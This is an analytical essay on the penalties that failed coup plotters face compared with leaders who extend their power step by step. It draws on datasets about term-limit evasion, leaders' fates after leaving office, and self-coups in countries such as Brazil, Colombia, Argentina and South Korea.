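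The ministers most at risk of losing their jobs held senior posts, such as vice president, or ran defence or foreign affairs. The risk was especially high if they were new to the job or came from outside the dictator's party. Loyal, long-serving ministers with minor portfolios were no more likely than usual to be removed. So dictators seem to have considered future threats as well as the one they had just survived.

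These figures measure how many ministers left office. They don't show whether a minister had joined the plot, or whether he retired comfortably or went to prison. They are more useful as evidence about bystanders, who can lose their positions because of a coup they did not support. An expected coup by someone else can therefore lower a minister's baseline.

Oswald, Walterskirchen and colleagues (2023), in *Replication of The Morning After*, reran the analysis and got exactly the same results from the original data and code. They then tried other statistical methods, and most of the findings held up. Two of their country-level tests did not reach statistical significance:

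- In one, they replaced actual coup attempts with the estimated risk of a coup and compared each leader only with himself in other years.
- In the other, they added measures of how the leader had already protected himself, such as paramilitary units that could counter the army, to the model with the most control variables.

The first test addresses a different question, because a leader who fears a coup is in a different position from one who has just survived an attempt. The second is more of a concern, because the leader's existing defences may account for part of the link between failed coups and purges. Oswald and colleagues still concluded that the original findings were robust, although the FLoRA Replication Atlas, an online register of replications, lists the outcome for Bokobza and colleagues as "mixed".

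### How a failed coup can strengthen its target

A failed coup can also strengthen the leader, so that the plotters lose their cause as well as their freedom. Muammar Gaddafi took power in Libya in a 1969 coup and at first ruled through a Revolutionary Command Council of twelve officers. He stepped down as prime minister in 1972 and gave up his remaining administrative duties in 1974, and his influence seemed to be fading. In 1975, a group of council members and army officers tried to overthrow him and failed.

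Gaddafi responded by cutting the council to five members, and he abolished it in 1977. He stopped recruiting officers on professional grounds and began filling sensitive army and security posts with members of his tribe, and later of his family. After an air force unit rebelled in 1980, he set up more armed groups outside the regular army. After another failed coup in 1993, he came to rely on a special guard for protection. He ruled largely without constraint until 2011.

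Libya is an extreme example of a common pattern. In dictatorships between 1946 and 2010, leaders tended to gain more personal control after surviving a coup. The clearest changes were in the security forces, where they purged officers and chose replacements for their loyalty. They also took more control of appointments to high office. The evidence that they gained more control over the ruling party's executive is weak.

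A dictator's allies can restrain him by threatening a coup. Once they have tried and failed, the threat is less frightening, at least for a while. The dictator also learns from the attempt who is disloyal, and the remaining elites have a reason to accept new security measures, since anyone who objects may look like a sympathizer. He can then much more easily take steps that would normally provoke resistance.

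Some surviving leaders may instead share power to try to remove the grievances behind the coup. But giving rivals more power makes it easier for them to organize another attempt, and their promises not to use that power against the leader are hard to believe.

Causation could partly run in the opposite direction, because a dictator who is already gathering power may provoke a coup. However, comparisons between each country and a weighted mix of similar dictatorships that had no failed coup also suggest that dictators gain personal control after the attempt.

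A failed coup meant to stop a leader from building up power can give that leader, in a few weeks, power that might otherwise have taken years of small steps to gain. Officers who care about their country's institutions should count this as part of the penalty for failure, even if they are willing to go to prison.

### Brazil's convictions and earlier impunity

Brazil's recent cases show how far punishment can reach when courts are independent. In September 2025 the Supreme Court convicted Bolsonaro and seven other prominent figures, including generals and former defence ministers. It was the first time Brazil had held former members of the military accountable for acts against the state, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Bolsonaro's Trial*. De Bruin and Sullivan point out that the leaders of the military regime that ruled from 1964 to 1985 have never been punished.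 Unlike the 2025 defendants, those leaders had managed to keep power.

In an 884-page report released in late 2024, the police initially accused a wider group, Bolsonaro and 36 other people, of attempting a coup. According to the report, the navy commander and the defence minister supported the plan, but the army and air force commanders refused to join. Their refusal prevented the coup, but Bolsonaro's online supporters then waged a campaign of false stories against people who had obstructed it. People who refuse to join a plot can therefore face retaliation even when it fails.

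Other people lost their posts or their freedom well before the main trial ended. Within months of taking office in January 2023, President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva replaced more than 100 military officers Bolsonaro had appointed. In December 2024 the authorities arrested Walter Braga Netto, Bolsonaro's running mate, and accused him of interfering with the coup investigation. He was the first four-star general to be arrested in the country's history.

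Police detained about 2,100 people after Bolsonaro's supporters stormed government buildings on 8 January 2023. By November 2024 the courts had convicted 265 people over the attack, equal to about one in eight of those detained, and more convictions could follow. Whether these followers belong in statistics about failed plotters depends on how broadly we define a conspirator. Counting everyone who marched would make the average punishment look much lighter than counting only those who planned the coup.

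Even a severe sentence from an independent court may not last. Before the court reached its verdict on Bolsonaro, members of Brazil's Congress had introduced a bill that could grant him an amnesty, Talking Points Memo reported. In this respect Brazil resembles the African cases, where the original sentence was often a poor guide to how long someone would spend in prison.

The outcome of Malanga's attack in the Democratic Republic of Congo was much harsher. The two countries give a sense of the range of recent outcomes, but we can't tell from two well-known cases whether punishment is becoming more or less severe worldwide.

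### Do failed plotters often come back?

Some leaders of failed coups later come to power. Jerry Rawlings led a failed coup in Ghana in May 1979, took power in another coup the following month, and did so again in 1981. Hugo Chávez was elected president of Venezuela six years after his failed coup there.

Both men are famous because they eventually won, which makes such comebacks seem more common than they probably are. Far fewer people remember the officers who failed once and disappeared from public life. Chin and Wright write that "a few" leaders of failed coups later came to power, but give no rate.

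Even on a generous guess, only a small share of failed coups had a leader who later ruled. The version of Powell and Thyne's data that Qi used contains 246 failed attempts. If ten of those had a leader who later ruled, the rate would be about 4 percent, and if twenty-five did, it would be about 10 percent. These figures are only illustrations. Anyone doing a careful count would have to allow for people who led several attempts and decide how to treat leaders who died in the attempt and so could not return.

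Not every exile who plots a return is comparable to the leader of a failed coup. After the 1986 uprising drove him from the Philippine presidency, Ferdinand Marcos planned coups from abroad but never regained power. David Dacko returned from exile to take over the Central African Republic in 1979 with the help of French forces. Both men had already ruled their countries, so their prospects are a poor guide to those of a colonel whose first attempt has just failed.

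A small chance of a comeback hardly changes the decision to attempt a coup. If winning is worth 100 and the average penalty for failing is 200, a 4 percent chance of winning later is worth 4, and less if the plotter has to spend years in prison first. The chance of a comeback could matter more to someone who overestimates it because Chávez comes easily to mind.

Plotters' chances of a comeback also depend on their kind of support. De Bruin and Sullivan distinguish between control of troops and weapons, which officers lose when a government dismisses them, and popular support, which a politician can keep after leaving office. Chávez relied on troops for his coup attempt and on popular support for his return. Rawlings came back by force within weeks, before the government could make his defeat permanent.

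Chin and Wright argue that leaders of failed coups are more likely to return if they escape punishment. That seems plausible, but popular leaders may be both harder to punish and more likely to win later, so leniency may not be the whole cause. De Bruin and Sullivan note that few constitutions explicitly ban people who attempted a coup from running for office, and that such bans can be difficult to enforce. A government that wants to keep a popular plotter out of politics may therefore have to rely on a criminal conviction, and on later governments letting it stand.

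## What happens when an incremental step is blocked

Failed coup plotters often end up in prison or exile. If small steps are the safer route to power, a president whose step fails should usually lose much less. Attempts to outstay a term limit are the best test of this, because the president has either left or stayed by a known date, and researchers can then trace what he tried beforehand.

### How often presidents try to stay

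*The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (Versteeg, Horley and colleagues, 2020) surveys presidential term limits around the world from 2000 onwards. It describes 234 incumbents in 106 countries, but it counts the dates on which terms ran out, so the same leader can appear more than once. Uribe, for example, appears as succeeding in evading his term limit in 2006 and failing in 2010.

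About a third of the incumbents who reached the end of their terms tried to stay in office, and outside the strongest democracies about half did. The survey found 60 attempts among 234 incumbents, or 26 percent, so the one-third figure presumably leaves out leaders who died or lost power before their terms ended.

Forty of the 60 attempts succeeded. None of the leaders simply ignored the constitution, although some had first come to power in a coup. Forty attempts relied on amending it, and 25 of those worked. The other 20 took four forms:

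- Five leaders introduced a new constitution and argued that terms served under the old one no longer counted. All five stayed.
- Six asked the courts to interpret the limit away, and five succeeded.
- Six tried to install a successor they could control, and two succeeded.
- Three delayed elections, and all three stayed.

All 16 attempts to abolish term limits by amendment succeeded, whereas 11 of the 15 attempts to add a single term this way failed. Versteeg and colleagues think that powerful presidents go straight for abolition, while those who are less sure of their strength ask for one more term. The difference therefore doesn't mean that a weak president would be safer asking for more. It also means that most of what we know about blocked attempts comes from presidents who were relatively weak or faced strong opponents.

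Zhu's dataset of term extensions since 1945 shows a similar pattern. Of the 83 attempts, 64 (77 percent) succeeded, compared with about half of coups.

| Method | Attempts | Successes | Success rate |
|--|--|--|--|
| Allowing re-election | 37 | 26 | 70% |
| Removing term limits | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| Declaring the leader president for life | 7 | 7 | 100% |
| Delaying elections | 5 | 5 | 100% |
| One-time extension for the current leader | 5 | 4 | 80% |
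| Changing the length of a term | 5 | 4 | 80% |
| Moving power to another office | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| Refusing to accept an election result | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| Ruling through a figurehead | 3 | 3 | 100% |
| Cancelling elections | 3 | 3 | 100% |
| Rigging an election | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Total | 83 | 64 | 77% |

Zhu points out that some of the most flagrant methods never failed and concludes that a leader's power matters more than the legality of the method. Leaders who control the courts, the legislature and the security forces can succeed even with blatant methods.

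The perfect record for figureheads is misleading, however, because Zhu includes a figurehead case only if a separate database of world leaders lists the former president as still in charge. This excludes the failures, in which a president picks a successor and then loses control of him. In the survey by Versteeg and colleagues, which includes such cases, four of the six attempts to rule through a successor failed.

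The figures for refusing an election result also conflict. The table has no successes in three attempts, but the text of Zhu's thesis mentions one success in four. *Autocoups Redefined* (Zhu 2024) used an earlier version of the data with one success in four, so the thesis probably kept the old wording by mistake. The earlier version had 110 attempts, 27 more than the later one, but its overall success rate was almost the same, at 79 percent.

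### How attempts fail

In the survey of attempts since 2000, popular resistance explains the vast majority of failures. People can easily tell when a president has reached a term limit, and a proposed amendment gives opponents something specific to fight. Resistance could be especially effective when it brought together parties, students, trade unions, businesses and clergy.

Similar protests can leave presidents in very different positions. Protesters set fire to the legislature in Burkina Faso in 2014 and in Paraguay in 2017, both times over a plan to let the president run again. President Blaise Compaoré of Burkina Faso resigned and fled the country, but President Horacio Cartes of Paraguay gave up the plan and completed his term.

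Other presidents back down before anyone defeats them. In Zambia in 2001, Frederick Chiluba's side drafted a bill to let him run for a third term. The day before it was due to go to parliament, Chiluba realized it might not pass and withdrew his support. Versteeg and colleagues count this as a failed attempt, even though parliament never voted.

Courts seldom stop a president. Versteeg and colleagues found that only Colombia's Constitutional Court did so. The court in Niger tried, but President Mamadou Tandja pressed on until the army removed him. Courts more often help the president, playing some part in 30 percent of the successful attempts. Uribe's orderly defeat was therefore unusual. A president can obey a court ruling and still look respectable, but withdrawing a bill may not satisfy a crowd that has just burned down parliament.

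### How many presidents lose office

The most direct measure of what leaders lose when they fail would be the share of failed attempts that ended with the leader's removal. Zhu codes failures this way, but the published tables don't show how many of the 19 leaders lost office and how many completed their terms.

At most 23 percent of the 83 attempts ended in the leader's removal, and that assumes all 19 leaders lost office. The true share must be lower, because some of these leaders served out their terms. For example, Zhu lists Donald Trump's refusal to accept the 2020 election result, and Trump left office on the scheduled day.

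If half of coups fail and governments jail or execute about 60 percent of the conspirators in failed coups, someone who joins a coup has roughly a 30 percent chance of prison or execution. Even the upper bound on the risk for leaders who try to extend their terms is lower than that, and losing office is usually a much lighter penalty than prison or death.

Zhu's dataset may also hide some of the mildest failures, because it combines a leader's attempts when there were several and puts the details in a notes field. Uribe and President Carlos Menem of Argentina each won one extension, failed to win another, and stayed in office until the end of his term. Both may therefore appear among the 64 successes.

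But there are two reasons to be cautious about this comparison.

Some of the gap between the two penalties may reflect where people make these attempts. Thirty of the 83 term extensions (36 percent) took place in democracies, compared with 20 percent of coups. Leaders in democracies are more likely to face independent courts and opponents who expect to compete with them again. A fairer test would compare plotters and presidents who failed in the same country at about the same time.

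Leaders who win a term extension may still fall later. Zhu cites a count by the political scientist Alexander Baturo in which 62 percent of leaders who extended their terms in non-democratic countries since 1945 were eventually overthrown or assassinated in office. But leaders of autocracies often fall this way. Coups account for nearly a third of their exits, and regular transfers of power for just over a fifth. Zhu also compared leaders who extended their terms with those who took power by ordinary means or in a coup and, after excluding tenures shorter than 180 days, found no significant difference in how long the three groups lasted. These findings give little reason to think that the extension itself leads to a violent end.

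In *Autocoups Redefined*, Zhu writes that incumbents face "minimal consequences in case of failure", but gives no figures for this. Zhu also warns that failed attempts often lead to protests, violence and even civil war. Both can be true if most of the harm falls on other people. In Cameroon in 2008, dozens of people died when President Paul Biya used force against riots that were partly about his plan to abolish term limits. The plan succeeded and Biya stayed in power.

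### Why a blocked step costs the president so little

*Lawful form.* A president who proposes an amendment is using a constitutional procedure, so if parliament rejects the amendment, prosecutors have no obvious crime to charge him with. A plotter who sends tanks to the presidential palace has committed a crime whether or not he wins. A president can still break the law while pursuing an amendment, by bribing legislators or overspending on a campaign, but a prosecutor would have to prove that separately.

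*Deniable intent.* A president can let other people ask for the change. In Rwanda in 2015, about 3.6 million people signed petitions calling for President Paul Kagame to be allowed to run again. Parliament drafted an amendment, and more than 98 percent of voters approved it in a referendum. Kagame announced his candidacy only after it passed, and presented his decision as a response to the public's request. If the amendment had failed, he could have said he had never asked for it. Chiluba also avoided committing himself while his supporters ran an aggressive and sometimes violent campaign.

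A blocked president is still in office. He commands the police and the army, at least formally, makes appointments, and controls much of the budget. In many countries he also keeps his immunity from prosecution until he leaves, so anyone who wants to punish him has to act against a sitting president. After a failed coup, the leader the plotters tried to remove usually decides their fate.

*No single moment triggers punishment.* Campaigns to extend a term can include petitions, speeches, a draft law, a vote and a court case. When an extension happened in stages, Zhu had to date it by choosing one important event, such as a vote or a referendum. Opponents face a similar problem in deciding when a president has gone too far, and the president can stop before they agree. This protection is weaker for term limits than for most other small steps, because the end of the term gives everyone the same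 deadline.

Versteeg and colleagues note that, despite these advantages, a failed amendment still uses up a president's political capital and may damage his legacy. A president whose court reform fails in his first year can try again in his third, but a term-limited president whose reform fails in his last year may not have time to.

The end of the term also affects whether an attempt is worthwhile. The president in the earlier example, who wanted to weaken the courts, kept his office whether or not the law passed. A president at his term limit loses office if his attempt fails, but he would also lose it by doing nothing. Failure therefore leaves him worse off only by the extra damage from trying.

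Suppose staying on is worth 20 to him, leaving office is worth −50, and a failed attempt would lose him another 2 in prestige. S is then −50 and C is 52, so the break-even chance is (−50 + 52) / (20 + 52), or about 3 percent. In the earlier example, which had the same gain and the same loss of prestige, the break-even chance was 9 percent. A president who dreads leaving office can therefore have good reason to try even when he expects to fail, as long as failure wouldn't be much worse for him than an ordinary departure.

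### Attempts that never enter the data

Researchers can't count every president who considers staying in office, so Versteeg and colleagues included any attempt that reached a formal stage, such as a draft amendment or a court case. For less formal proposals, they asked whether the president had taken concrete steps and whether the idea had caused serious unrest.

By these criteria, Chiluba's withdrawn bill counts but several other episodes don't. Jerry Rawlings, by then Ghana's elected president, later admitted he had wanted to stay past his term limit, but he took no action because he knew he would fail. In Argentina in 2012, suggestions that President Cristina Fernández de Kirchner might run for a third term led to huge street protests, but she never publicly supported the idea and it went no further.

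Leaving out such cases probably makes attempts to stay look more successful than they are. If another 20 presidents tested the idea and quietly dropped it, counting them would lower the survey's success rate to 40 out of 80, or 50 percent, about the same as for coups. Leaving them out probably also makes failure look more damaging than it is, because the missing presidents are the ones who lost least.

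Term limits may also be a poor guide to other small steps. Most constitutional promises are vaguer, so governments can break them less obviously. China's government, for instance, routinely restricts speech without removing the constitution's protection of it, but Xi Jinping's allies amended the constitution in 2018 so that he could serve more than two terms. Quieter steps, such as filling a regulator with loyal officials, probably provoke less resistance and do a president less harm if they fail. But a step that directly threatens powerful people, such as replacing the army's senior commanders, could be far more dangerous than a bid for another term.

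### Menem and Uribe

Menem became president of Argentina in 1989, when the constitution barred immediate re-election. A 1994 amendment permitted one re-election, and he won a second term in 1995. He then argued that his first term should not count, because it had begun under the old rules. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this argument in March 1999, according to Zhu. Menem accepted the decision and left office that December.

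His legal argument was defensible by international standards. Since 2000, all five leaders who relied mainly on a new constitution to restart the count of their terms have succeeded. Argentina's court was unusual in rejecting the argument.

Menem was later prosecuted, but he also had further success in politics. In 2001 he spent about five months under house arrest during an investigation into illegal arms sales to Croatia and Ecuador. He ran for president again in 2003 and won the most votes in the first round, but withdrew before the run-off, which he seemed certain to lose. He became a senator in 2005 and kept his seat until he died in 2021. In 2013 a court sentenced him to seven years for the arms sales, but his immunity as a senator kept him out of prison, and another court later acquitted him.

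The arms sales took place in the early 1990s, years before Menem's failed bid to stay in office, and the charges had nothing to do with term limits. Leaving office made him easier to prosecute, but he would have left on the same day if he had never tried to stay. His house arrest therefore resulted from losing the presidency rather than from trying to keep it. If he had expected to be arrested, he would have had another reason to try.

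Menem could run in 2003 because Argentina's constitution lets former presidents return after sitting out a term. This made his defeat in 1999 less final. Versteeg and colleagues cite an argument by legal scholars Rosalind Dixon and David Landau that presidents are more likely to obey such a limit because they can hope to come back.

Uribe had no such option after the Constitutional Court blocked his referendum. The same court had allowed the amendment that made his first re-election possible, reasoning that two consecutive terms did not threaten the separation of powers. It decided that a third would, noting that another re-election would weaken the check provided by the constitution's limit on how many officials a president could appoint in one term. The first extension did not make the next one easier, because the judges considered how much power the two would give him together.

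Uribe remained one of Colombia's most influential politicians. His former defence minister, Juan Manuel Santos, won the 2010 election, and after they fell out, Uribe founded a new party and won a Senate seat in 2014. In 2025 a judge convicted him of procedural fraud and bribing witnesses and sentenced him to 12 years of house arrest, but an appeals court overturned the conviction that October. The case grew out of his dispute with a left-wing senator over alleged links to paramilitary groups, not out of his attempt to stay in office.

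Some of Uribe's allies did go to prison over a term extension, but only over the one that succeeded. In 2015 Colombia's Supreme Court convicted two of his former ministers of bribing legislators to support the amendment that allowed his 2006 re-election. Winning the vote did not protect the people who had broken the law to secure it, and they fared worse than the president who benefited.

Neither Menem nor Uribe faced legal punishment for the failed bid itself. Both were popular enough to win elections afterwards, and both lived in countries where a former president could safely join the opposition. Presidents without those advantages may find it much harder to accept defeat.

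### Giving up a step and repairing the damage

Calling a small step reversible can mean either that the power-seeker can give it up without much harm to himself or that the country can repair the damage to its institutions after it succeeds. Chiluba's retreat is an example of only the first, because his bill never became law and there was no damage to repair.

Uribe gave up his bid for a third term in Colombia, but the earlier amendment that had let him seek a second stayed in force, and Santos used it to win re-election in 2014. Congress abolished presidential re-election in 2015, more than ten years after it had first allowed Uribe to run again. In Argentina, the rule that gave Menem his second term stayed in force after he left office.

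Successful term extensions seem to do lasting damage to democracy. Zhu compared each country's Polity score, which runs from −10 (full autocracy) to +10 (full democracy), before and after coups and term extensions. Comparing each country with itself removes the effect of permanent differences between countries. Scores fell after a term extension and were still lower two years later. They fell more sharply after a coup but usually returned to their earlier level within two years.

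This doesn't mean a country is better off after a coup. Most coups happen in autocracies, where a return to the earlier score may only mean a return to dictatorship. Countries with already low scores also have less to lose. And two years is a short time to judge a repair, as Colombia's experience shows.

Still, a plausible reason for the difference is that a leader who extends his term stays in power and can block attempts to restore the limit. In Nicaragua, the Supreme Court cleared President Daniel Ortega in 2009 to run for re-election in 2011, and the National Assembly abolished term limits in 2014. Ortega could have backed away from either step if it had met strong resistance. Once both had succeeded, his opponents had no similar way to undo them, because he controlled the institutions they would have needed.

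## When incremental power-seekers face a plotter's penalties

Menem and Uribe lost little when their last bids for another term failed, partly because both could safely go into opposition. Leaders who broke the law to build up their power may not be able to do that. Each step may have carried only a small risk, but together the steps can leave a leader with as much to lose as someone who led a failed coup, in which case moving gradually mostly postpones the danger.

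### How the exit cost grows

The exit cost is what a leader could lose by leaving office, such as immunity, wealth, liberty or life. A lawful step, such as an amendment that passes a free vote, adds little to it. An unlawful one, such as bribing legislators or jailing a critic on false charges, gives a later government something to prosecute, and the officials who carried out the order may testify in return for a lighter sentence. Immunity and loyal prosecutors prevent prosecution while the leader is in office, so the liability can grow for years before the leader faces any charges.

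Suppose each unlawful act has a 10 percent chance of leading to a conviction after the leader loses power. If the risks are independent, ten such acts bring a 65 percent chance of at least one conviction. In practice, the risks may not be independent, because a successor may pursue all of the acts if he is hostile to the leader and none if he is friendly. The leader's risk of conviction then depends mainly on who succeeds him, which gives him a strong reason to choose his successor or stay in power.

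A high exit cost can also make a desperate gamble look sensible. Imagine a leader whose final term is about to end. He can leave and accept the exit cost, or attempt a self-coup, which is worth 100 to him if it succeeds. If it fails, his penalty is 200 whatever he did before, because a second life sentence would add nothing to the first. In the break-even formula, S is minus the exit cost and C is 200.

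| Exit cost | Break-even chance of success |
|--|--|
| 0 | 67% |
| 100 | 33% |
| 180 | 7% |

Like the plotter who expects a purge, the last leader can accept very poor odds, because failure would add only 20 to his losses.

This pressure depends on a deadline. If the last leader could stay in office without acting, his baseline would be zero and he too would need a 67 percent chance of success. Leaders with a lot to hide are therefore most likely to gamble when they expect to lose an election or reach the end of their last term.

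The political scientist Hein Goemans has applied similar reasoning to war. A leader who expects his opponents to overthrow him has little to lose by starting a conflict, and victory might save him. He tested part of this argument in *Which Way Out?* (Goemans 2008), using data on 2,130 leaders who held power between 1919 and 2003. Leaders who started international conflicts were less likely to lose office by force than leaders at peace, while defeat made a forced exit more likely. This is only indirect evidence about self-coups, and leaders who already felt secure may have been more willing to start conflicts.

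Chin and Wright argue in Talking Points Memo that punishing failed plotters should deter others, since plotters who have already failed don't have to be persuaded to give up power. But they say that threatening to punish a leader who is still in office can backfire, because it gives him a reason to stay.

### Why some presidents won't leave

If exit costs matter, presidents with more to lose should be more likely to break term limits. Baturo (2010) examined this in *The Stakes of Losing Office, Term Limits and Democracy*, using presidents who served between 1960 and 2005. The sample covers countries whose president was elected for a fixed term and could not be removed by a legislative vote of no confidence. It excludes military juntas, monarchies and one-party states.

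Baturo argues that among presidents who face similar constraints from other institutions, the value of office and the consequences of leaving should together influence whether a president tries to stay. Office is worth more where the public sector is large and corruption is common, because presidents can make more money from it. Leaving is worse where they are less likely to keep their wealth and immunity.

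Baturo developed the argument in a 2014 book, *Democracy, Dictatorship, and Term Limits*, concluding that the income available from office and concerns about future immunity and status determine whether a president tries to stay on. According to a review of the book, more than a quarter of the 200 term-limited presidents elected between 1960 and 2010 managed to extend their stay.

This supports the idea that presidents consider what will happen to them after they leave office. It is weaker evidence that each unlawful step makes them more afraid to leave. A country's level of corruption is a poor measure of what its president has personally done. Corruption may also make legislators cheaper to bribe, so presidents in corrupt countries may overstay partly because it is easier. The 2010 study also had to estimate some missing data, mostly for earlier years and poorer countries.

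Presidents can learn about their own prospects from what happened to their predecessors. Baturo's *Democracy, Development, and Career Trajectories of Former Political Leaders* traced the later careers of 1,171 leaders who left office between 1960 and 2010. For leaders in developing countries who left in a regular way, an average of 49 percent of their predecessors had stayed safe and gone on to another career. For those whose opponents forced them out, the average share of predecessors was 25 percent.

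In Russia, Boris Yeltsin wrote that he had wanted to set a precedent for treating former leaders with dignity, and he gave Mikhail Gorbachev a state residence for life. When Yeltsin resigned in 1999, he could point to Gorbachev's treatment, and Putin's first decree as acting president gave Yeltsin immunity from prosecution. But countries that treat former leaders well often have stronger institutions in general, so the 49 and 25 percent figures don't prove that a good example persuades leaders to leave office.

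### What happens to leaders after they leave

The main source on leaders' fates is Archigos, a dataset of political leaders in 188 countries. The version described in *Introducing Archigos*, by Goemans, Gleditsch and Chiozza, covers 1875 to 2004. An exit from office counts as regular if it followed the country's rules or conventions, as when a leader retires, reaches a term limit or loses an election. Irregular exits include coups, revolts and assassinations. The table shows the harshest punishment each leader suffered within a year of leaving.

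| How the leader left | Leaders | No punishment | Exile | Prison | Death |
|--|--|--|--|--|--|
| Regular exit | 1,893 | 93% | 5% | 2% | 0.2% |
| Irregular exit | 567 | 19% | 43% | 18% | 20% |
| Removal by another state | 72 | 22% | 54% | 22% | 1% |

About 7 percent of leaders who left office in a regular way suffered exile, prison or death, compared with 81 percent of those who left irregularly. *Which Way Out?*, which covers a shorter period, reports almost the same figures, 8 and 80 percent.

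Small steps can therefore be dangerous for a leader even when each one succeeds, if they make an overthrow more likely. At the rates in the table, a leader whose eventual exit has a 10 percent chance of being irregular has an overall chance of punishment of about 14 percent. If his conduct in office raises the chance of an irregular exit to 50 percent, that rises to about 44 percent.

However, Archigos doesn't separate leaders who gathered power step by step from those who never tried. The 1,893 regular exits include many prime ministers who lost an election and had no reason to fear their successors, so a leader who has jailed opponents can't assume he has the same 93 percent chance of a quiet retirement.

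The one-year limit also leaves out many punishments. Goemans and colleagues chose it to avoid counting punishment for what a leader did after leaving office, but prosecutors often need longer than a year. Menem's house arrest began about a year and a half after he left office, and Bolsonaro was convicted more than two and a half years after his term ended, so a one-year rule would miss both.

A regular exit also does not always mean that the leader chose to go. *Which Way Out?* counts an impeachment as irregular only if a constitutional court later finds it unconstitutional. If a president's self-coup fails and the legislature then lawfully removes the president, the exit would count as regular.

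### When a leader makes a sudden move and fails

Failed self-coups fall between blocked small steps and failed coups, because the leader breaks the law but still has the advantages of office when he acts. Chin and Wright find that the most common result of a failed self-coup in a democracy is impeachment and removal. In their dataset, only Bukele kept his office after a failed self-coup.

The table compares the consequences for leaders whom Chin and Wright discuss. Bolsonaro and Trump both acted after losing elections, so they were due to leave office anyway.

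| Leader | Effect on office | Criminal punishment |
|--|--|--|
| Abdurrahman Wahid, Indonesia | Removal in 2001 | None |
| Lucio Gutiérrez, Ecuador | Removal in 2005 | Several months in detention |
| Pedro Castillo, Peru | Removal in 2022 | 11 years and 5 months in prison |
| Yoon Suk Yeol, South Korea | Removal in 2025 | Life imprisonment |
| Jair Bolsonaro, Brazil | Departure at the end of his term | 27 years and 3 months in prison |
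| Donald Trump, United States | Departure at the end of his term | None |
| Nayib Bukele, El Salvador | None | None |

Three of the seven received long sentences, but none died for the attempt. The seven are well-known cases from countries with elections, so they can't give a reliable rate of punishment for self-coups in general. Dumarsais Estimé of Haiti, another leader on Chin and Wright's list, went into exile after his attempt in 1950 and died in the United States a few years later.

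Castillo was in custody from the day of his attempt, and Peru's Supreme Court sentenced him in November 2025 for conspiracy to commit rebellion. A Seoul court sentenced Yoon in February 2026 for leading an insurrection. Both men could appeal. Their penalties are much closer to those of failed plotters than to those of presidents who lose a vote on an amendment.

Bolsonaro's sentence may become shorter. On 6 December 2026 a majority of Brazil's Supreme Court voted to uphold a law that reduces penalties for crimes like his (Pugliesi 2026, *STF forma maioria pela Dosimetria que beneficia Bolsonaro*). His term could fall to 22 years and one month, according to an estimate in Bahia Notícias' *Pena de Bolsonaro pode cair de 27 anos para 22 anos*. The cut isn't automatic, because the court would have to set any new sentence (Jornal de Brasília 2026, *Definição de nova pena a Bolsonaro dependerá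 do STF*).

Bolsonaro is serving his sentence under house arrest, which he could leave in about three years, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Condenado a 27 anos, Bolsonaro pode deixar prisão domiciliar em 3 anos* (2026). The conviction may limit his career for longer than it limits his freedom, since Chin and Wright say that even a pardon would not let him run for president again.

Trump's position in January 2021 was similar to Bolsonaro's two years later, but the consequences were very different. The House of Representatives impeached him and the Senate acquitted him. Prosecutors later brought federal charges over his attempt to overturn the election, then dropped them after he won the presidency again in 2024. Winning back office can be the best defence for a former leader facing trial, for the same reason that staying in office was.

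Bukele backed down before closing the legislature. He faced no legal or political backlash, and voters re-elected him in 2024. His case is the closest in this group to a president dropping a bill that meets resistance. It may be less exceptional than it looks, because other leaders may have made similar threats and backed down too quickly for anyone to record a self-coup.

Most leaders have more trouble pulling back because a self-coup depends on others obeying an illegal order. According to *Why Militaries Support Presidential Coups* (Grewal 2024), self-coups failed in Guatemala in 1993, Indonesia in 2001, and Peru and Brazil in 2022 after the armed forces refused to support them. Once a president has asked generals to close a parliament, he can no longer deny his intentions, because the request is evidence against him and the generals witnessed it.

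### When small steps bring in the army

A leader can also suffer a plotter's penalties without making a sudden move. In Honduras, Zelaya's opponents saw his plan to consult voters on a new constitution as the first step towards re-election. Under the existing constitution, the penalty for even proposing to lift the ban on re-election was loss of office, so a step that would have been harmless elsewhere could end a presidency.

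Zelaya lost office in June 2009, when soldiers flew him out of the country, and he spent almost two years mostly in exile. He returned for good in 2011, after the courts dropped the criminal cases against him. His political movement survived, and his wife, Xiomara Castro, won the presidency in 2021.

Tandja got further in Niger, where he dissolved the parliament and the constitutional court that opposed him and then won a 2009 referendum that gave him three more years. Soldiers overthrew him in February 2010 and held him for more than a year before a court ordered his release. His extension had already succeeded, so a dataset that records only whether he got past the term limit would miss this penalty.

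Both men lost office and were either detained or exiled because they tried to extend their power. Failed plotters who are punished fairly lightly face about the same penalties. But two cases are too few to show how often small steps provoke a coup.

The Africa Center for Strategic Studies' *Term Limit Evasions and Coups in Africa* (2023, updated June 2024) finds that five of the eight African countries that had coups after 2015 (Chad, Gabon, Guinea, Sudan and Zimbabwe) had leaders who had evaded term limits. Those five leaders had been in power for a median of 30 years. It concludes that one kind of unconstitutional act leads to another.

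By the same figures, 5 of the 19 countries whose leaders had evaded term limits had coups in this period (26 percent), compared with 3 of the other 27 countries that had two-term limits (11 percent).

This difference fits the Africa Center's suggestion, but it comes from only eight countries, and one of the five is a doubtful example. Chad's Idriss Déby died of wounds from a battle with rebels before the army installed his son, so the takeover didn't punish Déby for staying too long.

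Leaders who evade term limits may also have been at greater risk from the start. Ten of the 14 who were still in power had reached office through a coup, a civil conflict or military support. In Archigos, leaders who entered office irregularly were more than three times as likely as other leaders to leave it irregularly. The term-limit evaders' dependence on armed supporters could explain both how they evaded the limit and why soldiers were a danger to them.

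Soldiers removed Guinea's Alpha Condé less than a year after his re-election to a disputed third term, but most of the other leaders had already held power for decades. A president who expects another 20 years in office may consider a coup at the end an acceptable risk. Soldiers who overthrow an ageing ruler may simply want his job. According to the Africa Center for Strategic Studies, the people who took over in Chad, Gabon, Sudan and Zimbabwe had belonged to the old regime or worked closely with it.

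Baturo's book reports a similar pattern worldwide, though the cause is similarly uncertain. Presidents without term limits are more likely to face a coup, an assassination or another unconstitutional removal, according to a project summary from the Research Council of Norway.

### Leaders voted out after years of gains

Some leaders who spent years weakening the checks on their power have had a gentler exit, by losing an election. Mahinda Rajapaksa's government in Sri Lanka abolished presidential term limits in 2010, but voters removed him in January 2015. He was back in parliament by that August and became prime minister again in 2019.

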